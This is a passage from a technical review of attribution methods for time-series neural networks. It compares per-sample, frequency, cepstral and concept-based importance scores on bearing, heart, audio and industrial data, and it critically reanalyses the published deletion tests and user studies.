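A score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for almost every input. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. According to *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of the linear classifier indicates whether the network encodes the concept, and the slopes indicate whether the prediction depends on it.

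The TCAV score counts only the signs of the slopes. If 80 inputs have a slope of 0.001 and 20 have a slope of −10, the score is 0.8, although on average the concept counts against the class. Slopes near zero also make the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe how one run can give 0.7 and the next 0.5, because each run draws different counterexamples. Using more counterexamples makes the vector more stable, but slopes near zero can still change sign. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several runs. Schnoor and colleagues instead compute one vector from all the examples and replace the count with a smooth version, in which a slope near zero counts as about half.

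### Simulated bursts as a concept

Using TCAV for bearing faults requires signals that differ only in the concept. Decker and colleagues simulate them with the standard signal model of a damaged bearing. In the positive examples, the strikes come at the fault frequency for the shaft speed, while the resonance, decay time, strength and noise vary. In the negative examples, the strike rate varies too. A linear classifier that separates the two groups must therefore rely on the strike rate.

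The researchers trained four convolutional networks (LeNet, AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet) and a Vision Transformer, all adapted from image recognition, to classify bearings as healthy, inner-ring faulty or outer-ring faulty. The recordings came from Case Western Reserve University and Paderborn University. For each fault type and speed, the researchers computed TCAV scores on 100 real signals, using 200 positive and 200 negative simulated examples, and averaged the scores over ten sets of simulations.

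The linear classifiers could clearly separate the two groups only in the activations of DenseNet and ResNet. For the other three designs, the vectors do not represent the concept reliably, so Decker and colleagues did not interpret the scores. They suspect that skip connections, which let activations bypass some layers, make the concept easier to separate. But Vision Transformers also have skip connections, so these cannot be the whole explanation.

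A network may encode the strike rate in a way that no linear classifier can capture, so a failed classifier does not prove that the network ignores it. On the Case Western data, all five designs had high accuracy, whether or not the concept was separable. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) trained linear readouts on the activations of two forecasting models. Trends and sudden shifts in level were easy to recover, but frequency content was among the hardest concepts to recover. TCAV may therefore be least reliable for frequency concepts, which per-sample scores also fail to show.

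### What the scores revealed about DenseNet

On the Case Western data, DenseNet had higher TCAV scores than ResNet for every fault type and speed, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Decker and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer DenseNet, because its predictions depend more on the property an engineer would look for.

For the networks trained on artificial damage from Paderborn, the classifiers could still separate the concept, but the TCAV scores were mostly around or well below 50%. Both networks encoded the strike rate, but a step towards the correct rate did not consistently raise the score of the correct fault. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks used other patterns in these signals, but TCAV cannot identify them.

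Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, found a similar gap between what nine pretrained forecasters, including a newer version of TimesFM, encode and what they use. They generated pairs of series that differed in a single parameter, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter, a linear readout recovered the parameter with more than 95% of the correlation that a well-informed reference achieved. But when the parameter changed, the median forecast response in the expected direction was 46% of the reference response. Three models responded to a change in trend slope in the wrong direction.

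On real damage from Paderborn, DenseNet's TCAV score for outer-ring faults was about 80% at both speeds, and the network recognised 89% of these faults (1,013 of 1,136). For inner-ring faults, the TCAV scores were much lower, and the network recognised only 60% (772 of 1,289). Decker and colleagues suggest that DenseNet neglects the inner-ring strike rate, which gives a developer a specific weakness to investigate.

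The low score may also be partly due to a poor simulation of the inner-ring fault. A crack in the inner ring turns with the shaft and moves in and out of the zone that carries the load, so its bursts grow stronger and weaker with each turn. The simulated bursts all have the same strength, so they resemble real outer-ring faults more than inner-ring ones. Simulating bursts of varying strength would test this explanation.

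Decker and colleagues computed the slopes behind the 80% figure at the last layer before the output. If the output is a plain weighted sum of that layer's activations, as is common, the slope is the same for every signal. Each concept vector then scores either 0 or 100%, so an average of 80% means that eight of the ten vectors pointed the right way, not that 80 of the 100 signals depended on the concept. At an earlier layer, the slopes could differ between signals.

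### A forecaster with built-in frequency scores

The methods above explain networks that someone has already trained. *FreqLens* instead presents a forecaster that produces frequency scores along with its forecasts. It describes the last 96 values of a series with 32 cosines, whose frequencies it learns during training. It then selects eight of them and passes each one through its own small network. A separate path processes the raw values. The forecast is

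ŷ = α · Σₖ cₖ + (1 − α) · r

where cₖ is the contribution of frequency k and also its score, r is the output of the raw-value path, and α is a learned weight.

The scores satisfy four axioms. They add up to the frequency path's output, and removing a frequency lowers that output by its score. A frequency with a coefficient of zero scores zero, and two frequencies that the model treats identically score the same. All four axioms hold because the output is a plain sum, Σₖ cₖ, in which each term is also its own Shapley value. They apply only to this sum, not to the complete forecast.

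The developers' claim that no earlier work gave frequency scores in forecasting an axiomatic basis is too broad. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already connected SHAP to frequencies in 2020, and in 2025 Kechris and colleagues proved completeness for frequency scores on any differentiable model, which includes most neural forecasters. The developers' forecaster may well be the first to combine learned frequencies with such axioms.

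It is less clear that the scores explain the forecasts. The developers tested the effect of deleting the highest-scoring frequencies, using data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Deleting eight frequencies, the number the model selects, changed the weather forecasts by only 0.000003. The correlation between the scores and the effects of deletion was at most 0.00024. By contrast, removing the raw-value path raised the mean squared error on traffic data from 0.27 to 3.14.

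These results suggest that nearly all of the forecast comes from the path without scores. The developers interpret α, which is about 0.6 for weather and traffic, as the share of the prediction that the frequencies explain. But α is only a weight, and a tiny contribution stays tiny even with a large weight. The axioms do hold by construction, as the developers reply, but they would also hold if the frequency path had almost no influence on the forecast.

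They also report that the model discovers natural cycles that they did not specify. On hourly traffic data, all five training runs found periods of about 24.6 and 11.8 hours. But the 32 frequencies start evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with periods from 96 down to 2 hours. If the grid includes both ends, it already contains periods of 24.3 and 11.5 hours before training. Because the runs start from the same grid, their agreement is weak evidence that the model discovered these cycles.

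On weather data, the "weekly" cycle was exactly 160.0 hours in all five runs. This is the longest period possible in the model, equal to ten input windows of 16 hours each (96 values at ten-minute intervals). The frequency had probably drifted to the edge of its range. Within one window, such a slow cosine is nearly a straight line, so it may represent the level or trend of the weather instead of a cycle.

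### What larger units leave out

Larger units are easier to name, but each kind gives up some of what per-sample or frequency scores provide:

| Units | What the scores add up to | Timing within the input | Patterns that nobody named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA sources | Change from the reference output | Available before summing over time | Included in components without labels |
| Trend and season | Change from the reference output | Available before summing over time | Left in the remainder or mixed into the other parts |
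| C-SHAP concepts | Change from the average background output | Lost | Mostly merged into "high frequency" |
| TCAV concepts | No total | Lost | Absent |
| *FreqLens* frequencies | Output of the frequency path | Lost | Sent through a path without scores |

The missing total matters most for TCAV. With complete scores, a large share on "high frequency" or the remainder is a sign that the named concepts do not cover the decision. TCAV scores have no such leftover share. If a bearing network relied on the tightness of the housing screws, low TCAV scores for the strike rates would rule out the expected explanation without pointing to another.

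Some researchers therefore let an algorithm find the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. *TimeSAE* (2026) learns such features for time-series models, then uses concept activation vectors to match them with named properties. *TSAE* (2026) does something similar for forecasters and also tests how altering a feature changes the forecast. A feature without a matching name still appears in the list, but someone has to work out its meaning from the signals that activate it.

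## Evidence from real signals and from users

Unlike in the four-frequency task, the correct explanation is not known for a network trained on real recordings. Researchers can still test an importance map by deleting what it highlights and seeing how the output changes, by checking whether it exposes a flaw in the network, or by asking its intended users. Most of the quantitative results come from deletion tests, and these results are harder to compare across bases than they seem.

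### Heart rate from a wrist sensor

A smartwatch measures the pulse with light. It shines a lamp on the skin and records how much light comes back, which rises and falls as blood passes through the vessels. Kechris and colleagues describe a few seconds of clean recording as two cosines,

x(t) = a₁ · cos(2πξt + β) + a₂ · cos(2π · 2ξt + β)

where ξ is the number of heartbeats per second and a₁ is larger than a₂. Arm movements add oscillations of their own, and a network that mistakes one of them for the pulse returns the wrong heart rate.

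The researchers computed frequency importance scores for KID-PPG, a convolutional network that estimates heart rate from such recordings. In one window its estimate was off by 0.93 beats a minute, and the scores peaked at the heart rate and at twice the heart rate. In another the error was 26.78 beats a minute, and the high scores were at frequencies unrelated to the heart. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they knew the true heart rate, which a wearer does not. Without a motion sensor for comparison, a peak at 2 Hz could mean a pulse of 120 beats a minute or a walk at two steps a second.

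Importance maps over time were of little use even when the true heart rate was known, because we can predict from what we know about the heart which frequency should matter, but not which moments.

For a numerical test, Kechris and colleagues used recordings of 15 people from the public collection PPG-DaLiA. They either deleted the highest-scoring features or kept only those, then measured how far the estimate moved. The table gives the average change in beats per minute:

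| Share of features | Delete: top frequencies | Delete: top samples | Delete: random frequencies | Keep: top frequencies | Keep: top samples | Keep: random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.125% | 66.39 | 10.13 | 8.53 | 37.98 | 94.58 | 123.71 |
| 25% | 133.56 | 50.86 | 37.03 | 20.08 | 57.27 | 100.39 |
| 50% | 127.13 | 104.84 | 68.34 | 9.86 | 58.61 | 66.67 |

Deleting the top features in a good importance map should change the model's output a lot, and keeping only those features should change it little. Frequency scores do better than per-sample scores on both tests, at every share of features tested. Deleting the top 3.125% of features changes the output more than six times as much with frequency scores as with per-sample scores.

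### Why 3% of frequencies is more than 3% of samples

Much of that gap would appear regardless of what the network had learned. Suppose an 8-second window has 256 samples, the heart beats 75 times a minute, and the two cosines have amplitudes of 1 and ½. The pulse completes ten cycles, so all its energy lies in four frequency bins: 10, 20 and their mirror images. The top 3.125% of coefficients is eight, twice as many as needed to erase the pulse completely. Eight time samples hold at most 11% of the energy, even if they are all at crests.

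The two deletions also damage the signal differently, because removing single samples disturbs every frequency. The "keep" test puts samples at an even greater disadvantage, because eight samples kept in an otherwise flat line form eight isolated spikes, unlike any pulse recording. This may be why keeping the best half of the samples (58.61) did no better than keeping the best quarter (57.27).

The comparison between top frequencies and random frequencies, 66.39 against 8.53, is more reliable because both deletions use the same basis. It shows that the scores found frequencies the network needed. Samples have no such comparison because the random deletions removed only frequency bins. As with the components of the brain recordings, deleting the strongest bins of each recording would be a stricter baseline. On a clean pulse, this would do as much damage as deleting by score. When movement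 is stronger than the pulse, the two rankings could differ, and the test would show whether the scores add anything beyond the strength of each bin.

The largest changes also look implausible. For a heart that beats 90 times a minute, a change of 133 would put the estimate at 223 or below zero. An average change that large suggests that the network was often processing signals very unlike those in its training data.

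### Samples, frequencies and the cepstrum on five datasets

Kechris and colleagues also compared bases on five public datasets, using a measure that adds up how much the prediction changes as features disappear in order of their scores. The competitor in the time domain was TIMING, a 2025 adaptation of Integrated Gradients that scores samples. With zeros as the replacement, the results were as follows, and higher is better:

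| Dataset | TIMING, samples | Integrated Gradients, frequencies | Integrated Gradients, cepstrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM (physical activity) | 0.602 | 0.624 | 1.230 |
| Boiler | 1.578 | 1.335 | 1.665 |
| Epilepsy | 0.060 | 0.144 | 0.712 |
| Wafer | 0.674 | 0.772 | 0.647 |
| Freezer | 0.409 | 0.252 | 0.726 |

Frequencies clearly beat samples on Epilepsy and Wafer, lost on Boiler and Freezer, and were about level on PAM. When the researchers filled the gaps with averages instead of zeros, samples won on PAM by 0.463 to 0.207. They conclude that the best basis depends on the task. The results support this, but they also depend on the value used to fill the gaps.

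The cepstrum's high values may reflect a stronger intervention as well as a better explanation. The cepstrum's first entry is the average logarithm of the signal's Fourier amplitudes, which is in effect the overall loudness. Setting that entry to zero divides the whole signal by the geometric mean of the amplitudes. If that mean is 100, the signal becomes 100 times quieter. No single sample or frequency has that much influence over the rest of the signal.

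### Spoken digits: the answer depends on the method

Vielhaben and colleagues tested four attribution methods in three bases on one network, which recognises spoken digits from raw AudioMNIST recordings with 96% accuracy. They began with an empty signal and added features back, highest score first, while recording the probability of the correct digit. They also deleted features from the full recording in the same order. The table gives the area under each curve. Higher is better for adding and lower is better for deleting:

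| Method | Add: frequency | Add: time | Add: time-frequency | Delete: frequency | Delete: time | Delete: time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Plain slopes | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

With LRP, adding samples back restored the digit better than adding frequencies back, but with Integrated Gradients, frequencies did far better. Deleting samples and deleting frequencies gave similar results for both methods. Within the time domain alone, the result for adding ranges from 0.32 to 0.73, so comparing a time map from one method with a frequency map from another could support almost any conclusion about whether time or frequency is the better basis.

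Vielhaben and colleagues do not use these areas to rank the bases. They warn that zeroing features produces signals unlike real recordings, and that this effect may differ between bases. They give more weight to the start of the curves, where few features have changed. There, the probability changed steeply for frequencies and time-frequency entries. The areas already give the start some extra weight because the share of changed features is plotted on a square-root scale, so the first 1% of features takes up a tenth of the axis.

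They also used entropy to compare how concentrated the maps were. LRP's entropy was lowest over frequency (6.00), followed by time (6.69) and time-frequency (7.26). They took this as a sign that frequencies are the most informative units for the network. But entropy grows with the number of units. An entropy of 6.00 corresponds to about 400 equally scored features, and 6.69 to about 800. A recording has 8,000 samples and, without the mirrored bins, about 4,000 frequencies. If the entropy covers the same features as the deletion test, the LRP map spreads over about 10% of the units in both time and frequency, and the value for frequency is lower entirely because there are half as many units.

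The plain slopes confirm that a map's entropy depends on its number of units. They are identical in each of the ten pieces of the short-time transform, so the time-frequency map repeats the frequency map ten times. Its entropy is 9.96, against 7.66 for the frequency map, and the difference of 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10. After adjusting for the number of units, LRP's time-frequency map is the most concentrated of its three maps, at under 4% of the units. This fits the distinct peaks the researchers saw in the time-frequency maps better than their own ranking does. They were puzzled by the high entropy and suspected that the sharp edges of the pieces caused it.

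A concentrated map can still be unfaithful. When Kechris and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on spoken digits, wavelet maps had by far the lowest entropy (1.30, against 6.31 for frequencies). But they also had the worst deletion score (lower is better), at 0.254, against 0.19 for frequencies and 0.097 for the cepstrum.

Attribution methods often conflict on real signals. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (*Don't get me wrong*, 2025) applied nine of them to convolutional networks on six real datasets and judged the results by five measures. Some methods were ahead on some measures, but none was consistently best. A convincing comparison of two bases would therefore need several methods in each.

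### Noise that gave the digit away

Networks with a known flaw provide a different kind of evidence. Vielhaben and colleagues added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every spoken zero in the training data and to no other digit. The network was about 94% accurate, but it had learned to identify zeros by the noise. When they added the noise to other digits as well, it classified 98% of the noisy recordings as "zero".

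In this network's frequency map, the relevance was concentrated between 0 and 50 Hz. The lowest frequency in a man's voice, called the fundamental frequency, is between about 85 and 155 Hz, so hardly anything below 50 Hz can be speech. In a network trained on clean recordings, the relevance was on the voice's fundamental frequency and its multiples.

Vielhaben and colleagues' own time map gave some sign of the shortcut, although they argue that such shortcuts can be found only in the frequency domain. The map marked the beginning and end of the recording, where nobody was speaking, and a developer who sees a digit recogniser respond to silence has good reason to investigate. The frequency map then showed what the problem was. If the noise had occurred only during speech, the time map would not have provided this clue.

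The published contrast between the two networks may also make that clue look stronger than it is, because the regular network received a clean recording and the flawed network a noisy one. An LRP score is the sample's value times a factor, so near-silent samples in a clean recording score close to zero under almost any network. Running the regular network on the noisy recording would show whether the silent parts also get credit from LRP in that network.

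Frequency maps also revealed a possible shortcut that nobody had planted. A network trained on spectra told male from female voices more accurately than one trained on waveforms (98% against 92%). For female voices, the spectral network's highest relevance was at 157 to 253 Hz, close to the usual range of 165 to 255 Hz, but also at 18 to 20 Hz, far below any voice. Vielhaben and colleagues attribute the low band to noise. The waveform network had no such band among its highest scores, so its strategy may have been sounder despite its lower accuracy. The known range of the human voice provides a reference for these scores, as the outer-ring rate does for a bearing.

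### The average level of a heartbeat

Vielhaben and colleagues examined a third network, which sorts single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. The recordings come from 47 people. Each input is a 1.5-second window holding one beat, padded if the beat is shorter. Cardiologists look at features such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the heart's main chambers contract.

For one normal beat, the time map highlighted this spike, as a cardiologist would hope. The frequency map assigned much of the importance to bin 0, the average level of the signal. Bin 0 had the highest score in 44.3% of recordings across the whole test set, and in an even larger share of normal beats. The researchers conclude that the network relies on the average level instead of medical features.

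A short calculation shows how the time map could mislead. Take a model that measures nothing except the average,

f(x) = (1/N) · Σₙ xₙ

A model that averages the N samples of a heartbeat recording has a slope of 1/N at every sample, so with a reference of zero the score of sample n is xₙ/N. The importance map is therefore a scaled copy of the heartbeat, with its highest point at the spike. A developer checking whether the model relies on the QRS complex would approve of it, even though it ignores the shape of the beat. In the frequency basis, the same model's entire score falls on bin 0, which corresponds to the mean.

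The evidence that this network has such a flaw is weaker than in the noise experiment. The researchers call 44.3% a majority, but in more than half of the recordings the highest score was outside bin 0, which holds the average level. Counting only the highest bin also favours the average level over a sharp spike, because the spike spreads across many bins. If bin 0 scored 30 and ten bins around 8 Hz scored 7 each, the spike would hold 70% of the total, but bin 0 would still be counted as the highest.

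Padding raises two further doubts if it consists of zeros. First, DFT-LRP drops samples equal to zero, which wrongly moved a tenth of the cosine detector's score to bin 0. Second, the average level would also depend on how much of the window the beat fills, and a cardiologist might legitimately use a beat's duration. Adding a small constant to the recordings and counting how many diagnoses change would directly test whether they depend on the average level. The 98% figure is the equivalent direct evidence for the noise shortcut.

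### What users found helpful

A developer looking for shortcuts in a model knows the explanation method and has time to study the importance map. Most intended users lack both the knowledge and the time, and only a few studies have asked them about explanations of time-series models.

The largest of these had 60 participants, mostly from a university environment. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, trained a model to predict how many sales deals a consultancy would close in a month. They divided the participants into three groups of 20 and showed everyone the same ten predictions, with LIME scores, with SHAP scores or with no explanation. After each prediction, participants answered yes or no:

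| Group | "Yes" answers out of 200 | Average satisfaction with explanations (0 to 5) | Trusted the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 86 | 2.95 | 55% |
| SHAP | 82 | 2.60 | 32% |
| No explanation | 7 | – | – |

The difference between having and not having an explanation was large and statistically significant, but LIME and SHAP were practically equal on the yes-or-no question. However, the groups answered different questions. Participants with scores said whether the explanation had helped them understand the prediction, while those who saw only the input and output said whether they had understood it. Even with scores, participants answered "no" more often than "yes".

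The users reported what they felt they understood, which may not match what the model did. For the December 2018 forecast, LIME's top feature was the hours sales staff spent in meetings, which it scored as strongly lowering the forecast. SHAP's top feature was November's meetings about top clients, and all five of its leading features raised the forecast. The two lists shared only three of their five features, yet the two groups of users found their explanations about equally helpful.

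The study is only loosely relevant to time series, because its inputs already had names. The model's inputs were five sales activities in each of four months, so a score belonged to something like "meetings about top clients, last month", which a participant could understand without knowing any signal processing. The result supports attribution with meaningful units, but it doesn't show how people would cope with 16,000 scores on a vibration recording.

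*Evaluating explainability of time series models*, by Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, involved people closer to the intended users. At two industrial sites, 14 control-room operators assessed explanations of transformer models. The operators compared explanations and rated their satisfaction. The researchers also tested forward simulatability, or how well a person can predict the model's output, which is a stricter measure than a rating because a prediction can be wrong. They concluded that the measures together gave a many-sided view of an explanation's quality and relevance to operators, but this conclusion does not favour any basis.

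Mević and Krivić, in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, interviewed four process engineers at the chipmaker Infineon about models that predict product quality from machine data. The engineers wanted to know why something had gone wrong and "where to look for errors". They also wanted to run a model alongside existing procedures until it had proved reliable. The interviews lasted 15 minutes each and the engineers made little use of AI in their daily work, so their answers describe expectations more than experience. Still, a score at a bearing's outer-ring rate would show an engineer where to look.

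For some users, scores may be the wrong format in any basis. Vielhaben and colleagues cite a study across images, text and time series in which people preferred seeing similar training examples to seeing relevance scores drawn over a time series. *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI in Industry* (Røkholt, 2026) also uses examples, teaching what a classifier treats as abnormal through simplified charging curves of electric cars. The experiment used language models as learners, and their performance after the lesson depended on the appearance and order of the examples. Røkholt warns that such models are limited stand-ins for human learners.

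None of these studies gave people per-sample scores and frequency scores for the same model and compared the results. Such a comparison appears to be missing from the literature, although much of the work on frequency scores is motivated by the claim that they are easier to understand. Kechris and colleagues call it an open challenge to measure how appropriate a basis is and how useful it is to practitioners.

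Bearing diagnosis would suit such a study. Two groups of engineers could judge the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, with one group seeing scores on the samples and the other seeing scores on the envelope spectrum. The researchers could then count how many errors each group caught. A third group should see the envelope spectrum without scores, because an experienced engineer may recognise a fault from the spectrum alone. In that case, the improvement would come from plotting the signal differently rather than from the scores.

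## Choosing a basis and the cost of a wrong choice

An engineer looking for a recurring fault can use an importance score for a specific frequency. For questions about a single event, the raw time axis may be the better basis.

### Events with a place in time

Suppose a model outputs the largest value in its window, and its input is 1,000 samples that are all zero except for a click of height 1 at sample 300. With zeros as the reference, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to sample 300, which is a complete and readable explanation. In the frequency basis, a click contains every frequency equally, so each of the 1,000 bins scores 0.001. The frequency map would look the same if the click moved to sample 700. This spread is unavoidable because, by the uncertainty principle, a signal of N samples with only one nonzero sample must have N nonzero Fourier coefficients.

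Most real events last longer than one sample, which narrows their spectrum somewhat. The QRS spike of a heartbeat lasts roughly a tenth of a second, or 7% of a 1.5-second window, but most of its energy spreads over about 15 frequency bins, up to roughly 10 Hz. A cardiologist would recognise the spike at once in the signal but struggle to do so from 15 bars in a spectrum. If a network uses the shape of the spike, per-sample scores can highlight it, although they can highlight the same samples for a network that only averages the signal.

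Rezaei and colleagues explained a network that classifies stars by how their brightness changes over one period. The physics behind these changes is well understood. In an eclipsing binary, two stars orbit each other, and the light drops twice per orbit, when one star passes in front of the other. Integrated Gradients marked these two eclipses. A Cepheid variable swells and shrinks, so its curve is close to a single sine wave. For a Cepheid, the scores covered almost the whole time axis, while the frequency map picked out the lowest nonzero frequency. The more readable basis therefore differed between two classes in the same dataset.

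Samples are also readable when each value means something on its own. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) examines a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 32 clinical measurements over 48 hours. Each score applies to one measurement at one time, such as lactate in the thirtieth hour. Lactate stood out for patients whose deaths the network predicted correctly, which agrees with medical evidence linking raised lactate to mortality.

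How useful such examples are depends on what the reader knows. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) warns that some time series are so unintuitive that even domain experts may struggle to interpret the parts most relevant to a model's output.

### Starting from the question

Kechris and colleagues make choosing a basis part of the task. They describe the signal and state what they want to learn about the model before picking a transform. For a brain recording, a user would choose independent components to find out which source triggered the alarm, or frequencies to find out which rhythm did. This approach works only if the user knows enough to ask a good question and match a transform to it. Kechris and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work.

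### Letting sparsity decide

Rezaei and Liu propose choosing the basis automatically by computing the scores in several bases and showing the user the sparsest map, the one with the fewest prominent scores. They assume that a sparser explanation is easier to understand and more likely to reveal the nature of the series. The candidate bases use samples, frequencies, time-frequency entries, differences between successive values, values measured from the minimum, and components from singular-spectrum analysis, which splits a series into trends and cycles.

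Their main argument for the new bases is that a reference input of zero has a definite meaning in each one, such as no oscillation, no change or no consumption.

The minimum-based change of basis does not help plain slopes, because subtracting the minimum leaves the slope with respect to each sample unchanged. Rezaei and Liu claim that a change of basis helps even methods that accept no reference, such as plain slopes, but in their own results for a ResNet, the sparsity of plain slopes is practically identical with and without the subtraction.

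To measure sparsity, they rescale the n scores of a map to values Eᵢ between 0 and 1 and compute

sparsity = (Σᵢ (1 − Eᵢ) / (n − 1))^β

with a constant β above 1 that spreads the results out. A map with one nonzero score gets 1 and a uniform map gets 0. Unlike entropy, the formula does not penalise a basis for having more units. For one series of electricity use, entropy rated the frequency map as simpler (3.35 against 3.50 for samples), but the formula rated the sample map as sparser (0.80 against 0.40), which matched its appearance.

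The rule picks the right basis in two simple cases. For the cosine detector, the frequency map scores 1 and the per-sample map scores at most 0.5. For the click, the per-sample map scores 1 and the frequency map scores 0.

On real data, Rezaei and Liu tested nine attribution methods and two networks. With Integrated Gradients and the ResNet, the sparsity values were as follows. A dash means that they did not test the combination or that the map failed a check of faithfulness:

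| Data | Samples | Differences | From minimum | Frequencies | Time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Engine noise (FordA) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Hand movement (GunPoint) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.88 | – |
| Heartbeats (ECGFiveDays) | – | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.63 | – |
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | – | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.76 | – |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
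| Electrical devices | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.54 | – |
| Earthquakes | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

In five of the eight datasets, the sparsest basis still runs along the time axis, as differences or as values measured from the minimum. The researchers had expected most of these results, except on GunPoint, where they predicted differences but found frequencies. They suspect that the slow hand movements contain only a few low frequencies. If so, the map is sparse because of the signal, regardless of how the network uses it.

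The choice of basis also depended on the network. With Integrated Gradients on ECGFiveDays, an InceptionTime network gave the sparsest map on plain samples (0.78), and the difference map failed the faithfulness check.

That check sets every feature with a non-negligible score to zero and records whether the predicted class changes. A map passes if the class changes for at least half of the series. On FordA, the class changed for 51% or 52% of the series with most methods in all three bases along the time axis. FordA has two classes of similar size, so about half of the predictions would change if the network put every altered signal in the same class, whatever the map had highlighted. Deleting a feature also changes the signal more in some bases than in others. Setting one difference to zero shifts all later samples, which may help explain why the class changed for 100% of the ECG5000 series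 when differences were deleted and for 5% when samples were deleted.

### Sparse maps that are hard to understand

Rezaei and Liu do not test their premise on readers, and a small example shows how it can fail. Suppose a model outputs the average of its input, and the input is the flat series 5, 5, 5, 5. Each sample scores 1.25, so the per-sample map has a sparsity of 0. In the difference basis the series becomes 5, 0, 0, 0, and the first entry gets the whole score of 5. That map has a sparsity of 1, but a reader could easily conclude that the model relied on the start of the recording, when the first entry actually sets the level of the entire series. Rezaei and Liu make this mistake more likely by drawing their difference scores on top of the original series for easier viewing. The frequency map is more helpful because it puts the whole score on bin 0, the average, but it has the same sparsity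 as the confusing difference map.

LIME's maps are sparse in any basis, but most of them failed the faithfulness check. In their later paper, Rezaei and colleagues call LIME's per-sample map of one periodic signal very misleading. Averaging 100 runs with different random seeds made the map less sparse and recovered the entire sine wave.

The later paper replaces the rule of showing only the sparsest map with advice to show both the time map and the frequency map. For a network that distinguished adults from newborns by their vital signs, the time map highlighted an unusual stretch of one recording, while the frequency map highlighted the average level. The two groups had considerably different averages in the training data, so a user who saw only the time map could have missed a likely shortcut. With Integrated Gradients and a ResNet, the two maps violated the uncertainty bound for 95% of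 the Australian electricity demand series but for none of the engine recordings. A second map often adds information, but the amount varies widely between datasets.

### One measure across five datasets

Kechris and colleagues compare bases on five datasets by how strongly the highest-scoring features affect the output, not by sparsity. TIMING represents the time axis in this comparison.

Ordinary Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero fades in the whole series at once, so the proportions between samples never change along the path. TIMING keeps random stretches at full strength and fades in only the rest. Let mₙ be 1 for a sample that fades in and 0 for one that stays. For one such mask, the score is

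φₙ = xₙ · mₙ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xₙ (αmx + (1 − m)x) dα

where the products inside the bracket apply sample by sample. TIMING averages this over many masks in which sample n fades in. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

The method does not make a periodic pattern readable. If each sample of the bin-50 cosine stays at full strength with probability ½, independently of the others, the cosine detector's scores become about ¾xₙ² instead of ½xₙ². The map has the same 100 humps, but the scores now sum to 375 for an output of 250.

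The measure, which Jang and colleagues call the cumulative prediction difference, adds up the changes as features disappear one at a time, starting with the largest absolute score:

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)‖₁

Here F is the list of class probabilities, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the signal without its top k features, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. The stepwise procedure prevents opposite effects from cancelling. If removing one feature raises a probability by 0.2 and removing the next lowers it by 0.2, removing both at once leaves that probability unchanged.

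The results with zeros as the replacement were mixed, and so are those with averages. The table adds Jang and colleagues' own results for ordinary Integrated Gradients on samples. Higher is better:

| Dataset | Samples, Integrated Gradients | Samples, TIMING | Frequencies | Cepstrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM (physical activity) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.207 | 1.183 |
| Boiler | 0.759 | 1.259 | 1.233 | 1.246 |
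| Epilepsy | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.141 | 0.795 |
| Wafer | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.772 | 0.244 |
| Freezer | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.252 | 0.646 |

No basis is best on every dataset. TIMING leads on Boiler, but its advantage of 0.026 over frequencies is smaller than the standard error of either result (0.065 and 0.038). The Boiler data also provide little evidence about long recordings, since they are simulated and each series has only 36 time steps, which gives 19 distinct frequencies per sensor.

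TIMING and the frequency scores differ in both method and basis. With Integrated Gradients in both bases, frequencies do better than samples on Boiler, Epilepsy and Wafer, and worse on PAM and Freezer. The margin on Boiler is large, 1.233 against 0.759, so TIMING's good result there comes from its masking, not from the time axis.

CPD is an incomplete guide to choosing a basis. Jang and colleagues warn that an ordering can inflate it by alternating between features with positive and negative effects, because every swing adds to the sum. The replacement value again affects the score, and on Wafer the cepstrum drops from 0.647 with zeros to 0.244 with averages. CPD also doesn't measure how meaningful a basis is to its users. The cepstrum leads on three of the five datasets in the table, but few people could interpret a single cepstral coefficient in data from a freezer.

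Like the deletion test on the heart-rate network, CPD also favours any basis in which the signal itself is concentrated. The energy model's output does not depend on the signal's frequency, yet for the bin-50 cosine, removing the top 10% of frequencies lowers the output from 250 to zero, while removing the top 10% of samples lowers it only to 200.

### Frequencies that fall between bins

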